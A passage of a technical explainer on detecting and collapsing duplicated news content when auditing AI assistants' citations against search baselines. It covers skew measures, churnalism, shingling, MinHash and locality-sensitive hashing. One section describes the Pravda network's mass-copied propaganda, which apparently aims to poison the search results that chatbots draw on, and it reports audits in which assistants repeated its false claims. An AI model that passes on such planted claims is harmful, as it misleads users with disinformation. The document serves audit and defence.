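# Collapsing Syndicated, Copied and Near-Duplicate Content in Baselines for Auditing AI Citations

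## Retrieval baselines and why copies distort them

An AI assistant with web search, such as ChatGPT, answers questions using pages it finds online and links to some of them as citations. Researchers audit these systems by collecting citations across many questions and identifying the publishers cited. Many auditors suspect that the assistant favours certain sources, such as large publishers or sites its maker owns. To test this, they can compare the citations with a retrieval baseline, the set of pages that an independent search returns for the same questions.

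Much online text appears more than once, which complicates the comparison. News agencies sell one story to many newspapers, publishers license each other's articles, websites reprint press releases, and scrapers copy whole pages, so a single report can fill a large part of a baseline. The auditor must decide whether to count the copies separately or collapse them into one unit.

### From question to citation

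Assistants seldom search for the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. In OpenAI's example, when a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for a conference where a particular drug came up. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar process for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. The model issues a set of related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out, so a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches for herbicides and chemical-free weeding. Google's ranking systems supply pages for these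 queries, and the model writes its answer from them and links to pages that support it. This technique is generally called retrieval-augmented generation.

Pages drop out at every stage between search and citation, and an outsider sees only the citations. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. If a newspaper never appears among the citations, the search may have missed its pages, or the assistant may have retrieved them but not cited them.

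A count of citations does not show preference by itself. Suppose Reuters receives 8% of an assistant's citations on foreign news. Reuters publishes so much foreign news that a careful reader with no favourites might cite it just as often. The auditor also needs to know Reuters' share of the pages that the assistant could reasonably have cited, which the baseline estimates. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) instead compares AI citations with the traffic that news sites receive, which tests whether assistants' citations are spread across sites differently from readers' visits. But a site's traffic covers everything it publishes, while a retrieval baseline contains only pages that match the questions.

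A skew is a difference between the assistant's shares and the baseline's. It is not necessarily a fault, since an assistant that cites fewer junk sites than a search engine returns also has a skew.

### Building the baseline

The auditor first chooses a set of questions, and this choice probably affects how much copying the baseline will contain, since a question about yesterday's news is more likely to bring up news agency stories than one about cleaning a pizza stone. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 questions, of which 5,000 were representative queries from real users and the rest covered shopping, debate topics, local services and general knowledge. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 trending queries over 40 days.

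Next the auditor enters the questions into a search engine, under conditions as close as possible to those in which the assistant answered. Grossman and colleagues used SerpAPI, a service that submits queries to Google and returns the results as data, and set it to simulate a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey. They collected all the benchmark responses within two days. Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for each query so that earlier searches could not influence the results.

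Results vary even under fixed conditions. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the two sets of Google results had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so identical sets score 1. The average for AI Overviews was 0.66. A small skew in a single run may therefore be noise. For this reason, *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health citations, repeats each query in its tests of developer interfaces.

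The auditor also has to decide how many results to keep. Most auditors keep the first page, which Grossman and colleagues justify because it receives over 97% of clicks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers, kept only five results per question, so a page missing from its baseline may have ranked sixth. It did not limit the number of citations from the AI Overviews, and collected 23,657 of them against 14,443 baseline sources. Because of this difference, it treats citations found only in the AI Overviews as less informative.

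The auditor then reduces each web address to a site name and labels the site with the attribute being audited, such as country or political leaning. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used outside databases to label sites by topic, popularity, credibility and political bias, and counted each address once per response. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted each host (the full site name in an address, such as en.wikipedia.org) once per AI overview.

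With labels in place the auditor can compute citation shares. In the notation of Li and colleagues, if host *d* appears in *c*(*d*) answers, its share is

*s*(*d*) = *c*(*d*) / (sum of *c* over all hosts).

If a host appears in 30 answers and all hosts together make 600 appearances, that host's share is 5%. The baseline's shares are calculated the same way, using pages of search results instead of answers. Using shares matters because the two lists differ in length. Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 4.3 addresses per response from AI search engines and 10.3 from Google and Bing.

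A baseline should be independent of the system under audit, but one from Google Search is only partly independent of Google's AI Overviews, which rest on Google's own ranking systems. The choice of engine also matters. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to agreement near the top of two ranked lists. The average over 100 queries was 0.14. Between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews, on the main set of queries, it was 0.23. The two search engines thus resembled each other less than Google Search resembled the system under audit, so an assistant could look skewed when compared with one engine and unremarkable when compared with the other. Since neither engine's first page is a neutral sample of the web, an audit's finding holds relative to the engine and date that produced the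 baseline.

### Three measures of skew

A small invented example will serve for all three measures. An assistant and a baseline draw on the same three sources.

| Source | Share of citations | Share of baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| B | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

The ratio in the last column is a source's citation share divided by its baseline share. Source A receives twice the citations expected from the baseline, and source C receives fewer than half. Ratios are easy to read but unstable for small sources, where one extra page in the baseline can halve the ratio. They are undefined for sources missing from the baseline.

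Total variation distance summarizes the whole list in one number, half the sum of the absolute differences in share. Here the differences are 25, 5 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 60, so the distance is 0.30. This means 30% of the citations would have to move to other sources for the two columns to match. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the assistant and the baseline have no source in common.

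The effective number of sources measures how concentrated the citations are. It is one divided by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which competition regulators use to judge how concentrated a market is. The assistant's index is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. Its citations are therefore as concentrated as if 2.6 sources had shared them equally. Carragher and Carley use the same index with shares in percent, so it runs up to 10,000 and the assistant would score 3,800.

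For the baseline, the index is 0.375 and the effective number is about 2.7, almost the same as the assistant's, but the source with the largest share has changed from C to A. The effective number doesn't depend on which sources hold the large shares, so an auditor who reported only concentration would find almost no difference, while the total variation distance shows that nearly a third of the citations go to different sources.

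All three calculations start from an existing list of sources. If the list counts copies as separate sources, that choice affects every figure.

### One story counted twelve times

Suppose a ferry sinks. Twelve newspapers print the same news agency story about it, and eight other outlets send their own reporters. A search returns one page from each outlet, so the auditor counts twenty sources with a 5% share each, for an effective number of 20. But only nine organisations gathered any information, namely the agency and the eight outlets that sent reporters.

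Now an assistant answers a question about the sinking with five citations, one to the agency's own site and four to outlets that sent reporters. The agency citation is to the same story the twelve newspapers printed, but the auditor counts the newspapers as 60% of the baseline with no citations, so the assistant appears to under-cite them. The agency has 20% of the citations and none of the baseline, so the ratio of its citation share to its baseline share is undefined.

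The error can also go in the opposite direction. A second assistant cites three of the twelve newspapers and two of the outlets with their own reporters. Newspapers with the agency story make up 60% of both the citations and the baseline, a ratio of 1, so the audit finds no skew between the two groups. But a reader who takes the five links for five separate accounts has only three, because three of the links carry the same agency story.

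Cases like this are common enough to matter. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) linked 18.9% of a large sample of news articles to a near-copy from another outlet, using a detector that looks only for similar text. Agency stories were among the main kinds. Among the sites that Zhang and colleagues compared, ChatGPT cited Reuters and AP more often than the search engines returned them, while sites such as CNN and USA Today featured more in the search results. Site names alone don't show how much of that gap reflects a preference for agencies and how much comes from other sites publishing the same agency reporting.

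The ferry example depends on what "source" means, and the word has at least four senses in this field. A page is a single document at a web address. An outlet is the publication that carries the page, which auditors usually identify by its site name. An owner is the company, person or state that controls one or more outlets. An origin is the person or organisation whose own information gathering or statement a report is based on. If a local paper that belongs to a national chain prints an AP story, the paper is the outlet, the chain is the owner and AP is the origin.

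The choice of level changes the figures. Grouping outlets by owner raised the Herfindahl index of news traffic by a median factor of 1.30 in Carragher and Carley's data on 77 countries. It would not fix the ferry baseline, though, since the twelve newspapers might have twelve owners. Site names are a rough guide even to outlets and owners. Li and colleagues count baike.baidu.com and zhidao.baidu.com as two hosts, although both belong to the Chinese search company Baidu, and caution that their results describe hosts rather than corporate ownership.

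### Search engines hide some copies, archives keep them

Some duplicates have usually been collapsed before the auditor begins. Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that when matching pages are very similar, it shows only the most relevant. Other Google systems try to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it, and generally allow no more than two listings from one site among the top results. The two-listing rule limits any single outlet's share of a search-engine baseline, whether or not copying is involved.

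Google does not disclose how similar two pages must be before it filters one out. An older technical document, Google's *XML API reference*, says the filter acts on documents that "contain the same information", which could cover much more than near-identical text. Neither description makes clear how the filter treats twelve printings of an agency story that differ in headline and length. The filter is on by default in Google's search interface for programmers, but can be turned off by setting its value to 0, according to *customsearch v1*, a specification of that interface. An auditor with access could run each question with the filter on and off and compare the results. This would be a rough test, because the same setting also controls the limit on results from a single site.

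AI assistants can also collapse copies themselves. Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* (2025), written by two Microsoft product managers, says that language models group near-duplicate addresses into a cluster and choose one page to represent it, sometimes an outdated version or one the publisher did not intend. It adds that syndication, the licensed republication of an article on other sites, makes the original harder for these systems to identify. If an assistant treats the ferry story this way, one of the twelve newspapers gets a citation and eleven get none. To the auditor, this would look like a strong preference for that newspaper, although the system had only picked one copy to represent the group.

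By contrast, *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) is a searchable index of news from a raw web archive, Common Crawl. It covers about 1.36 billion articles collected between August 2016 and April 2026, with duplicates deliberately left in so that researchers could study syndication and churnalism (journalism made mainly from press releases and agency copy). A story that forty sites printed appears forty times if the crawler reached all forty, but often it didn't. The archive is skewed towards outlets that offer machine-readable feeds, lacks paywalled articles, and has shrunk since mid-2023, around the time many publishers began to block its crawler.

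The archive's index also matches exact strings of text and does not rank articles by relevance. A search for "inflation" matched 37,189 articles from one 48-hour period in June 2022. An auditor therefore has no top results to use as a baseline and has to write a rule for choosing among the matches. Random sampling, the obvious choice, would include each story in proportion to its number of copies. The twelve printings of the ferry story would then carry twelve times the weight of a report printed only once, whereas a search engine might have shown all twelve, or three, or one. So two auditors who put the same questions to the same assistant can start from baselines with very different amounts of copying, even before either collapses any copies.

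## How one report comes to appear on many sites

A copy is a page that repeats an earlier report and adds no original reporting. Its wording may be identical, lightly edited or completely new. Most copying is legal and routine. How a site obtained the story affects what an auditor can see. A newspaper that pays for an agency story may print the agency's name above it, while a site that takes the story without permission has a reason to leave the name off.

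### Agency stories and press releases

Clients of a news agency such as AP, Reuters or Britain's Press Association (PA) can print its stories whole, shorten them or work them into their own articles. Rodier and Carter note in *Online Near-Duplicate Detection of News Articles* (2020) that editors often cut agency stories to fit a printed page or add local context to them. Editors may also remove the agency's name and the dateline, the opening words that give the reporter's location.

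Credits are therefore a poor guide to who did the reporting. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) examined all 2,207 domestic news items that five British national newspapers published in two weeks of 2006, and searched for matching agency copy. Only 1% of the items credited PA or another agency, while 72% had a named journalist's byline. Yet 30% repeated material from agencies or other media almost word for word, and another 19% depended mainly on it. One front-page *Daily Telegraph* story about problems at the Wembley stadium site ran under a reporter's name, although PA had distributed most of its key facts and quotations the day before and the rest had appeared in two other newspapers.

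Newsrooms need no licence to use a press release, since the company, ministry or charity that issues it wants them to use it. A newspaper may trim the text and add a byline. The best evidence of where the text came from is the release itself, if the auditor can find it. Lewis and colleagues found that 10% of the newspaper items they studied came wholly from public relations material and 9% mainly from it. These figures are cautious, because the researchers counted only what they could verify. Another 13% of items looked like public relations work, but the researchers couldn't trace the source. In one case, *The Times* repeated a Ministry of Defence release about a George Cross award almost verbatim.

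A press release can also reach newspapers through a news agency. Of 259 stories that seemed to come wholly from public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy. A small group, Friends of Norfolk Dialect, sent a typed release to 13 regional outlets and agencies. Local radio and news agencies picked it up, and *The Times* and the *Guardian* followed. An auditor who traced the national stories back only as far as an agency would have missed that they originated with the dialect group.

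In total, 60% of the newspaper items came wholly or mainly from ready-made material taken from agencies, other media and press releases. Only 12% contained no such material that the researchers could detect. The journalist Nick Davies called the practice churnalism in the book *Flat Earth News* (2008). The Euromedia Research Group notes that Davies was reporting research commissioned from the same Cardiff University team, so the book's figures don't independently corroborate the article's.

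*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the longer report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, links churnalism to workload. British national newspapers carried an average of 14.6 broadsheet pages of editorial content in 1985 and 41 in 2006, while the number of journalists stayed fairly static. Reporters at the Press Association (PA) described writing up to ten stories a day. As *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recounts, the METER corpus, which Clough and colleagues described in 2002, had already measured how British newspapers reused PA stories, from verbatim reprints to heavy rewriting.

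### Sister papers and licensed articles

A company that owns several newspapers can run one article in all of them without buying it from anyone. Often little changes except the name at the top of the page. Rodier and Carter mention single documents that appear under the branding of several newspapers in one group. If the page doesn't name the parent company, the auditor needs an ownership database to see the connection.

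Common ownership leaves plenty of room for this kind of sharing. In Carragher and Carley's ownership data, 76.9% of 3,540 owners have just one outlet, but those outlets receive only 27.5% of the traffic. The other 72.5% goes to outlets whose owners have more than one.

In syndication, one company publishes material from another. This includes single articles, regular columns, and the stories that a broadcast network supplies to its affiliates, the local stations that carry its programmes. The copies usually have a credit line and, on some sites, a tag in the page's code that points to the original.

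### How common copying is

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (November 2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales counted copies from several of these routes together. They drew 200,000 English-language articles at random from CC-News, a public archive of news pages. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. Using a program that compares short runs of words, they linked 37,705 of the articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. The program grouped these linked articles into 12,243 clusters of near-copies.

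| Outlets in the cluster | Clusters | Share of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,550 | 62% |
| 3–5 | 3,858 | 32% |
| 6–10 | 670 | 5% |
| 11–50 | 165 | 1% |

The researchers call 18.9% a lower bound, mainly because the sample holds only about 28% of the archive. If only two outlets printed a story and one copy is in the sample, the chance that the other is there too is about 28%, so the program would miss the link nearly three times out of four. If twelve outlets printed it, the chance that a sampled copy has at least one other copy in the sample is 97% (1 − 0.72¹¹), but on average only three or four of the twelve would be there, so the table makes clusters look smaller than they are. The program also misses reworded copies.

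False links push the figure the other way. Some pages matched only because they shared a login notice or other standard text. But when the researchers deleted lines that appeared in many articles and reran the program, the share stayed at 18.9%.

To find out what kinds of copying lay behind the links, they labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Relation between the two pages | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
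| Shared within one owner's titles | 40 |
| Syndication | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator republishing another outlet | 1 |
| Program error | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels from each article's title and first 1,500 characters. It could also see the program's similarity score, which may have influenced its labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, 70 linked and 30 unlinked for comparison, without seeing the drafts. They agreed in all 100 cases on whether one page depended on the other or on a shared source, but chose the same label in only 84. Seven of the 16 disagreements were between agency copy and sharing within a group, which are hard to tell apart when sister papers all carry one agency story. The finding that most links are real is therefore more reliable than the split between 52 and 40.

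The same overlap may help explain why only eight pairs were labelled as press releases, although the Cardiff team traced 19% of newspaper items mainly or wholly to public relations. Each pair received a single label, so a release that an agency had turned into a story could be labelled as agency copy. The methods also differed. The Cardiff researchers searched by hand for the material behind each item and included items that depended on it only in part, whereas the CC-News program could only match pages with nearly the same text.

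Neither study gives a rate that an auditor could apply to a baseline. The Cardiff figures describe the domestic news of five newspapers in 2006, and CC-News is a general archive, not a set of search results.

### Aggregators, scrapers and language models

An aggregator republishes other outlets' articles, in full or as excerpts, and often links to the publisher. A scraper copies articles without a licence. Its operator can drop the credit, change the headline or translate the text, and the wording may be the only remaining sign of the source. The CC-News labels include only one aggregator pair, but an archive of news sites may hold few of the sites that copy in these ways, so the labels don't show that such copying is rare on the open web.

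Language models can remove even the shared wording. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the researchers told a small model, phi4, to rewrite 200 articles as a different newspaper would report them, keeping every fact, name and number. The rewrites averaged 75% of the original length, and the text-matching program linked none of them to their originals. The remaining trace is the content, chiefly the names, figures and quotations. The CC-News articles were published before such models were widely used, so the 18.9% figure is almost no guide to how often models rewrite articles this way.

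### The Pravda network

One well-documented operation scrapes and machine-translates text on a very large scale. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report from VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, describes 193 connected sites that published no original material. They copied pro-Russian content from Russian news agencies, Telegram channels and other social media accounts, and the websites of local institutions. Researchers now usually call the operation the Pravda network because many of its web addresses contain "pravda", the Russian word for "truth".

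The sites present themselves as separate local outlets. Many are named after a city or region, such as Kherson or Crimea, and a later group covers whole countries, including France, Germany and Poland. VIGINUM connected them through shared servers, page code and layouts. Five sites aimed at Western readers published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023. Errors in the text show that software translated it. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column".

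The French site copies without a licence, but it names a source at the foot of each article, which British newspapers rarely did with agency copy. An auditor who reads the page, instead of recording only the site name, can often use that credit to start tracing the article to its origin.

Few people visited these sites directly. The five Western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. But they could still reach the top of search results on narrow subjects. VIGINUM's French example didn't appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate". A baseline built from general questions would probably contain few of these pages, but obscure questions about current events could bring in many.

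The network has since expanded, although counts of its sites vary. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations, reports more than 150 websites and over 80 languages. The network's top five sources in March 2026 were the Russian outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.

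DFRLab also followed a single claim through the network. Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station, published an article saying that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". On February 3, 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels carried the claim, in languages from French to Greek. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place.

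An auditor who counted site names would find 21 sources for this call, the station and twenty others, though all of them go back to one article. The count depends on how much of each site name the auditor compares. The German, French, Dutch and Spanish versions that DFRLab shows have different full site names, but all four end in news-pravda.com. Counting full names, as Li and colleagues did in their audit of Baidu and Google, gives four sources, while counting only the ending gives one. Software that compares wording would help little here, because a German page and a Spanish page share few words.

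### How often assistants cite the network

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, argue that the network's real target is chatbots, which it reaches by flooding search results and web crawlers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, phrasing each claim in three ways. A third of the answers repeated the false claim. United24 Media reports that 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked directly to the network's articles.

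*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, found less Pravda network content in assistants' answers than NewsGuard had. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from two countries. Of 416 answers, 34 (8%) linked to the network, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four used the link to support a false claim. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34, and questions about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories produced the other 20. The paper concluded that assistants cite the network where reputable outlets have published little, known as a data void. It also criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

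Later results are just as mixed. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that chatbots repeated the network's claims in half of NewsGuard's tests in January 2026. Volny's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots and found the network named as a source in two. Language seems to matter. When asked about an invented Danish victim of an attack in Ukraine, Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Pplware took its account of that test from France 24, whose journalists had repeated an experiment by Nordic reporters.

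NewsGuard and the April 2025 researchers both based most of their questions on the network's own claims, so rates of 8% or 12% can't represent everyday use. But *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), a broader audit based on claims that people might want to check, lists News Pravda among the most prominent non-credible sites that assistants cited. The most-cited sources overall included Wikipedia and several fact-checkers.

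Citation counts can also miss the Pravda network's influence. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite the network's pages as sources. An assistant that cites one of these articles may pass on the network's claims without naming the network.

Blocking known sites might not solve this either. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that assesses disinformation risk, tested two models on claims favourable to the Kremlin that mainstream outlets had not covered. One test excluded 191 sites from Claude Sonnet 5's searches, which cut the number of answers in which those sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim changed little (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). Other sites may have carried the same claims, though 34 answers are too few to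 tell.

### Borderline cases

Whether a page is a copy depends on whether anyone gathered new information for it, which is sometimes hard to settle. Suppose a reporter at one of the twelve newspapers with the agency's ferry story phones the family of a passenger from the newspaper's town, and the newspaper adds two paragraphs about that passenger. The page is still a near-duplicate, meaning that its text is almost the same as another page's. Rodier and Carter's definition of the term allows for short passages that appear in only one of the documents. But the page now has two origins, the agency for the sinking and the newspaper for the passenger.

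Whether a mixed page counts as a copy or an origin depends on the question. If a user asks how many people died, the page is a copy because it repeats the agency's figure, but if the user asks about the passenger, the newspaper is the origin. Ideally, an auditor would classify the passage that supports the answer instead of the whole page. That takes far more work, and mixed pages are not rare. In the Cardiff sample, 13% of newspaper items combined copy from agencies or other media with other information. An auditor who can't check passages could reasonably treat a page with two added paragraphs as a copy, as long as the audit states the rule.

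Suppose two newspapers separately interview the ferry company's spokesman, who tells both that the captain had slowed down. Neither page is a copy, even if the quotations match word for word, because each reporter got the statement directly from him. The second newspaper's page would be a copy if it had taken the quotation from the first. But both pages rest on one person's word, so they have a single origin for that claim.

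Outsiders have difficulty telling these situations apart. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* checked 40 pairs of articles that its software had selected as differently worded reports of the same event. Seven pairs shared a source, either one agency story or one interview retold. In a similar case from the GDI test, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It answered that all the reports it had found came from the state outlets Sputnik and TASS, both citing Russia's defence ministry. Whether or not one outlet copied the other, the ministry is the only origin of the claim.

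A press release creates the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital announces that it treated forty survivors. One newspaper prints the release unchanged. Another phones the wards, confirms the number and then prints the same words. The two pages are identical, but by the definition the second isn't a copy, because that newspaper gathered information.

Unless the newspaper mentions the phone call, an auditor will collapse the two pages and give the newspaper no credit for checking. Lewis and colleagues faced the same limit. They found that 87% of stories relied on a single primary source, and that newspapers visibly tried to verify it or put it in context in only half of those. The other half would include stories whose reporters checked a claim but did not mention doing so. The BBC's *Today* programme did make its scrutiny visible when an online finance company publicised a survey claiming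 that young people were growing more impatient. Newspapers reproduced the release fairly uncritically, but *Today* put the company's owner on air with a psychologist, who disputed the survey's worth. The survey's findings still had one origin, but the programme added an assessment that the newspapers lacked.

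## Near-duplicate text and how it is detected

Before collapsing copies, an auditor has to find them, usually by comparing the wording of pages to identify near-duplicates. When two news pages share a long passage, usually one copied the other or both took it from another source, although wording alone can't prove that two pages have the same origin.

The method dates from the 1990s. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) set out the mathematics, and *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues) applied it to 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine. At a 50% similarity cut-off, 12.3 million pages fell into clusters, 5.3 million of them in clusters of identical pages. The program that linked 18.9% of CC-News articles to a near-copy works in much the same way.

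### Extracting the article

A news page contains menus, advertisements, legal notices and links to other stories as well as the article. This boilerplate causes detection methods to miss some duplicates, because two sites that print the same agency story put different menus around it. It also causes false matches between unrelated stories on one site, because their pages share the same menus.

Most programs begin with an extractor, software that tries to keep the headline and body text and discard the rest. Rodier and Carter used a commercial extractor, Diffbot, which occasionally returned nothing usable. They counted those pages as originals, so some copies went undetected.

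Extractors also make less obvious mistakes. Small differences in page code can make an extractor keep different parts of two pages that look identical to a reader. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) tested four extractors on 186,819 pairs of web pages that should have had the same content, because the code of both pages named the same preferred address. With two of the extractors, Boilerpipe and Trafilatura, about a quarter of the pairs ended up with no text in common.

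The researchers then judged 400 pairs whose similarity had changed drastically after extraction. In almost all of them, the score for the full page text was correct. However, in a separate sample of 500 pairs, spread evenly over the range of similarity, Boilerpipe and Trafilatura found more of the real near-duplicates than the full text did, but also produced more false matches. An auditor could compare pages both ways and read the pairs on which the two scores disagree.

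### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

After extraction, the program usually converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation. It then cuts the text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. The 12-word sentence "The ferry sank off the coast just before dawn on Sunday morning" has eight five-word shingles, starting with "the ferry sank off the" and "ferry sank off the coast".

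If another newspaper changes "coast" to "island", the two versions share only three of their eight shingles, because the other five include the changed word. Each version also has five shingles of its own, which makes 13 distinct shingles. The Jaccard similarity is 3/13, or 0.23, although the sentences differ by one word.

The same change barely lowers the similarity between longer texts. A 400-word article has 396 shingles if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle leaves 391 shared shingles out of 401, a similarity of 0.98. The table also includes two edits that newspapers often make to agency stories.

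| Change | Shared shingles | Distinct shingles in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a 12-word sentence | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| One word in a 400-word article | 391 | 401 | 0.98 |
| Last 30% of the article cut | 276 | 396 | 0.70 |
| 300 new words added above the article | 396 | 696 | 0.57 |

With shorter shingles, small changes in wording lower the similarity score less. The two ferry sentences have a similarity of 0.54 with three-word shingles and 0 with ten-word shingles. But short phrases such as "on Sunday morning" also appear in unrelated articles, so chance matches are more common with shorter shingles. Rodier and Carter tested lengths of three and four words, while Fröbe and colleagues used eight.

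### Containment

The last two rows of the table show a weakness of Jaccard similarity. When an editor cuts the last 30% of a story, every remaining word comes from the original, but the similarity falls to 0.70. When a newspaper prints the whole story below 300 words of its own, the similarity is 0.57, and a program with a threshold of 0.6 would miss the copy.

Broder defined a second measure, containment, for such cases. The containment of page A in page B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of shingles in A:

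*c*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

All 276 of the shortened story's shingles appear in the original, so its containment in the original is 1. The original's containment in the shortened story is 276/396, or 0.70. Because containment depends on direction, a program has to calculate it both ways to catch shortened copies as well as copies with additions.

Containment can be high even when most of the longer page is original. A reporter might write a 1,000-word investigation and quote a 60-word police statement in full. The statement's page then has a containment of 1 in the investigation, though nearly all of the investigation is new. An auditor who merged pages on containment alone would treat the investigation as another copy of the statement. It is safer to use containment to find pairs that need a closer look, or to record only that the quoted passage came from elsewhere.

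### Estimating similarity with MinHash

Storing and comparing every shingle in a large collection takes a lot of memory and time. MinHash replaces each page's shingles with a short list of numbers, called a sketch. A program can then estimate the Jaccard similarity of two pages by comparing their sketches.

The technique uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies the function to every shingle on a page and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.

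The ferry sentences show why. They have 13 distinct shingles between them, and because the hash function behaves like a random shuffle, each shingle is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If one of the three shared shingles receives it, both versions keep that number. Otherwise, only one version has the shingle, and the other keeps a larger number. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/13, which is the Jaccard similarity.

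A single hash function gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the test with many different functions and uses the fraction that agree as its estimate. With *k* functions and a true similarity of *s*, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *k*).

The CC-News program uses 64 functions. For a pair whose true similarity is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.06, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.54 and 0.66. Pairs close to the threshold can fall on either side of it by chance. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. Using 200 instead of 64 reduces the standard error at 0.6 to about 0.035.

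The program can't calculate containment from a sketch alone. If it also stores the number of shingles on each page, it can calculate the overlap from the estimated Jaccard similarity, but the result is unreliable when one page is much shorter than the other. For example, the police statement and the investigation have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.06, and the standard error with 64 functions is about 0.03.

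### Finding pairs to compare

Comparing every pair of pages soon becomes impractical as a collection grows. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on large datasets, calculates that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. At a million comparisons per second, checking them all would take about five days, and checking ten million documents would take more than a year.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of this work. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* (2011) describes it as a way to focus the search on the pairs most likely to be similar. The program divides each sketch into groups of numbers called bands, so a sketch of 64 numbers might have 16 bands of 4. Two pages become a candidate pair if all four numbers match in at least one band.

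The chance of this follows from the MinHash result. Each number agrees with probability *s*, so all *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s*^*r*. The band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that at least one band matches is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With 16 bands of 4, the results are as follows.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
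|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |

The chance that a pair becomes a candidate rises steeply around a similarity of 0.5, so the filter removes most of the less similar pairs before the comparison stage. But it also loses 11% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each would catch more of these pairs, but would also let through more unrelated ones. A program can remove the unrelated pairs afterwards by checking each candidate's similarity, but it can't recover pairs the filter missed.

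Many audits are small enough to skip this step. A baseline of 1,000 questions with ten results each has 10,000 pages and about 50 million pairs, which would take less than a minute to compare at Leskovec's speed. Even 11,500 questions, the number Grossman and colleagues used, would take about two hours. Auditors can compare every pair in baselines of this size and avoid the errors that bands introduce, but archives such as CC-News are too large for that.

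### SimHash

SimHash is an alternative that reduces each page to a single short fingerprint. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes how Google researchers used it on 8 billion pages. The program weights each word or phrase and hashes it to a string of 64 ones and zeros. It keeps a total for each of the 64 positions, adding the weight of each word or phrase whose string has a one there and subtracting the weight if the string has a zero. The fingerprint has a one wherever the total is positive and a zero elsewhere.

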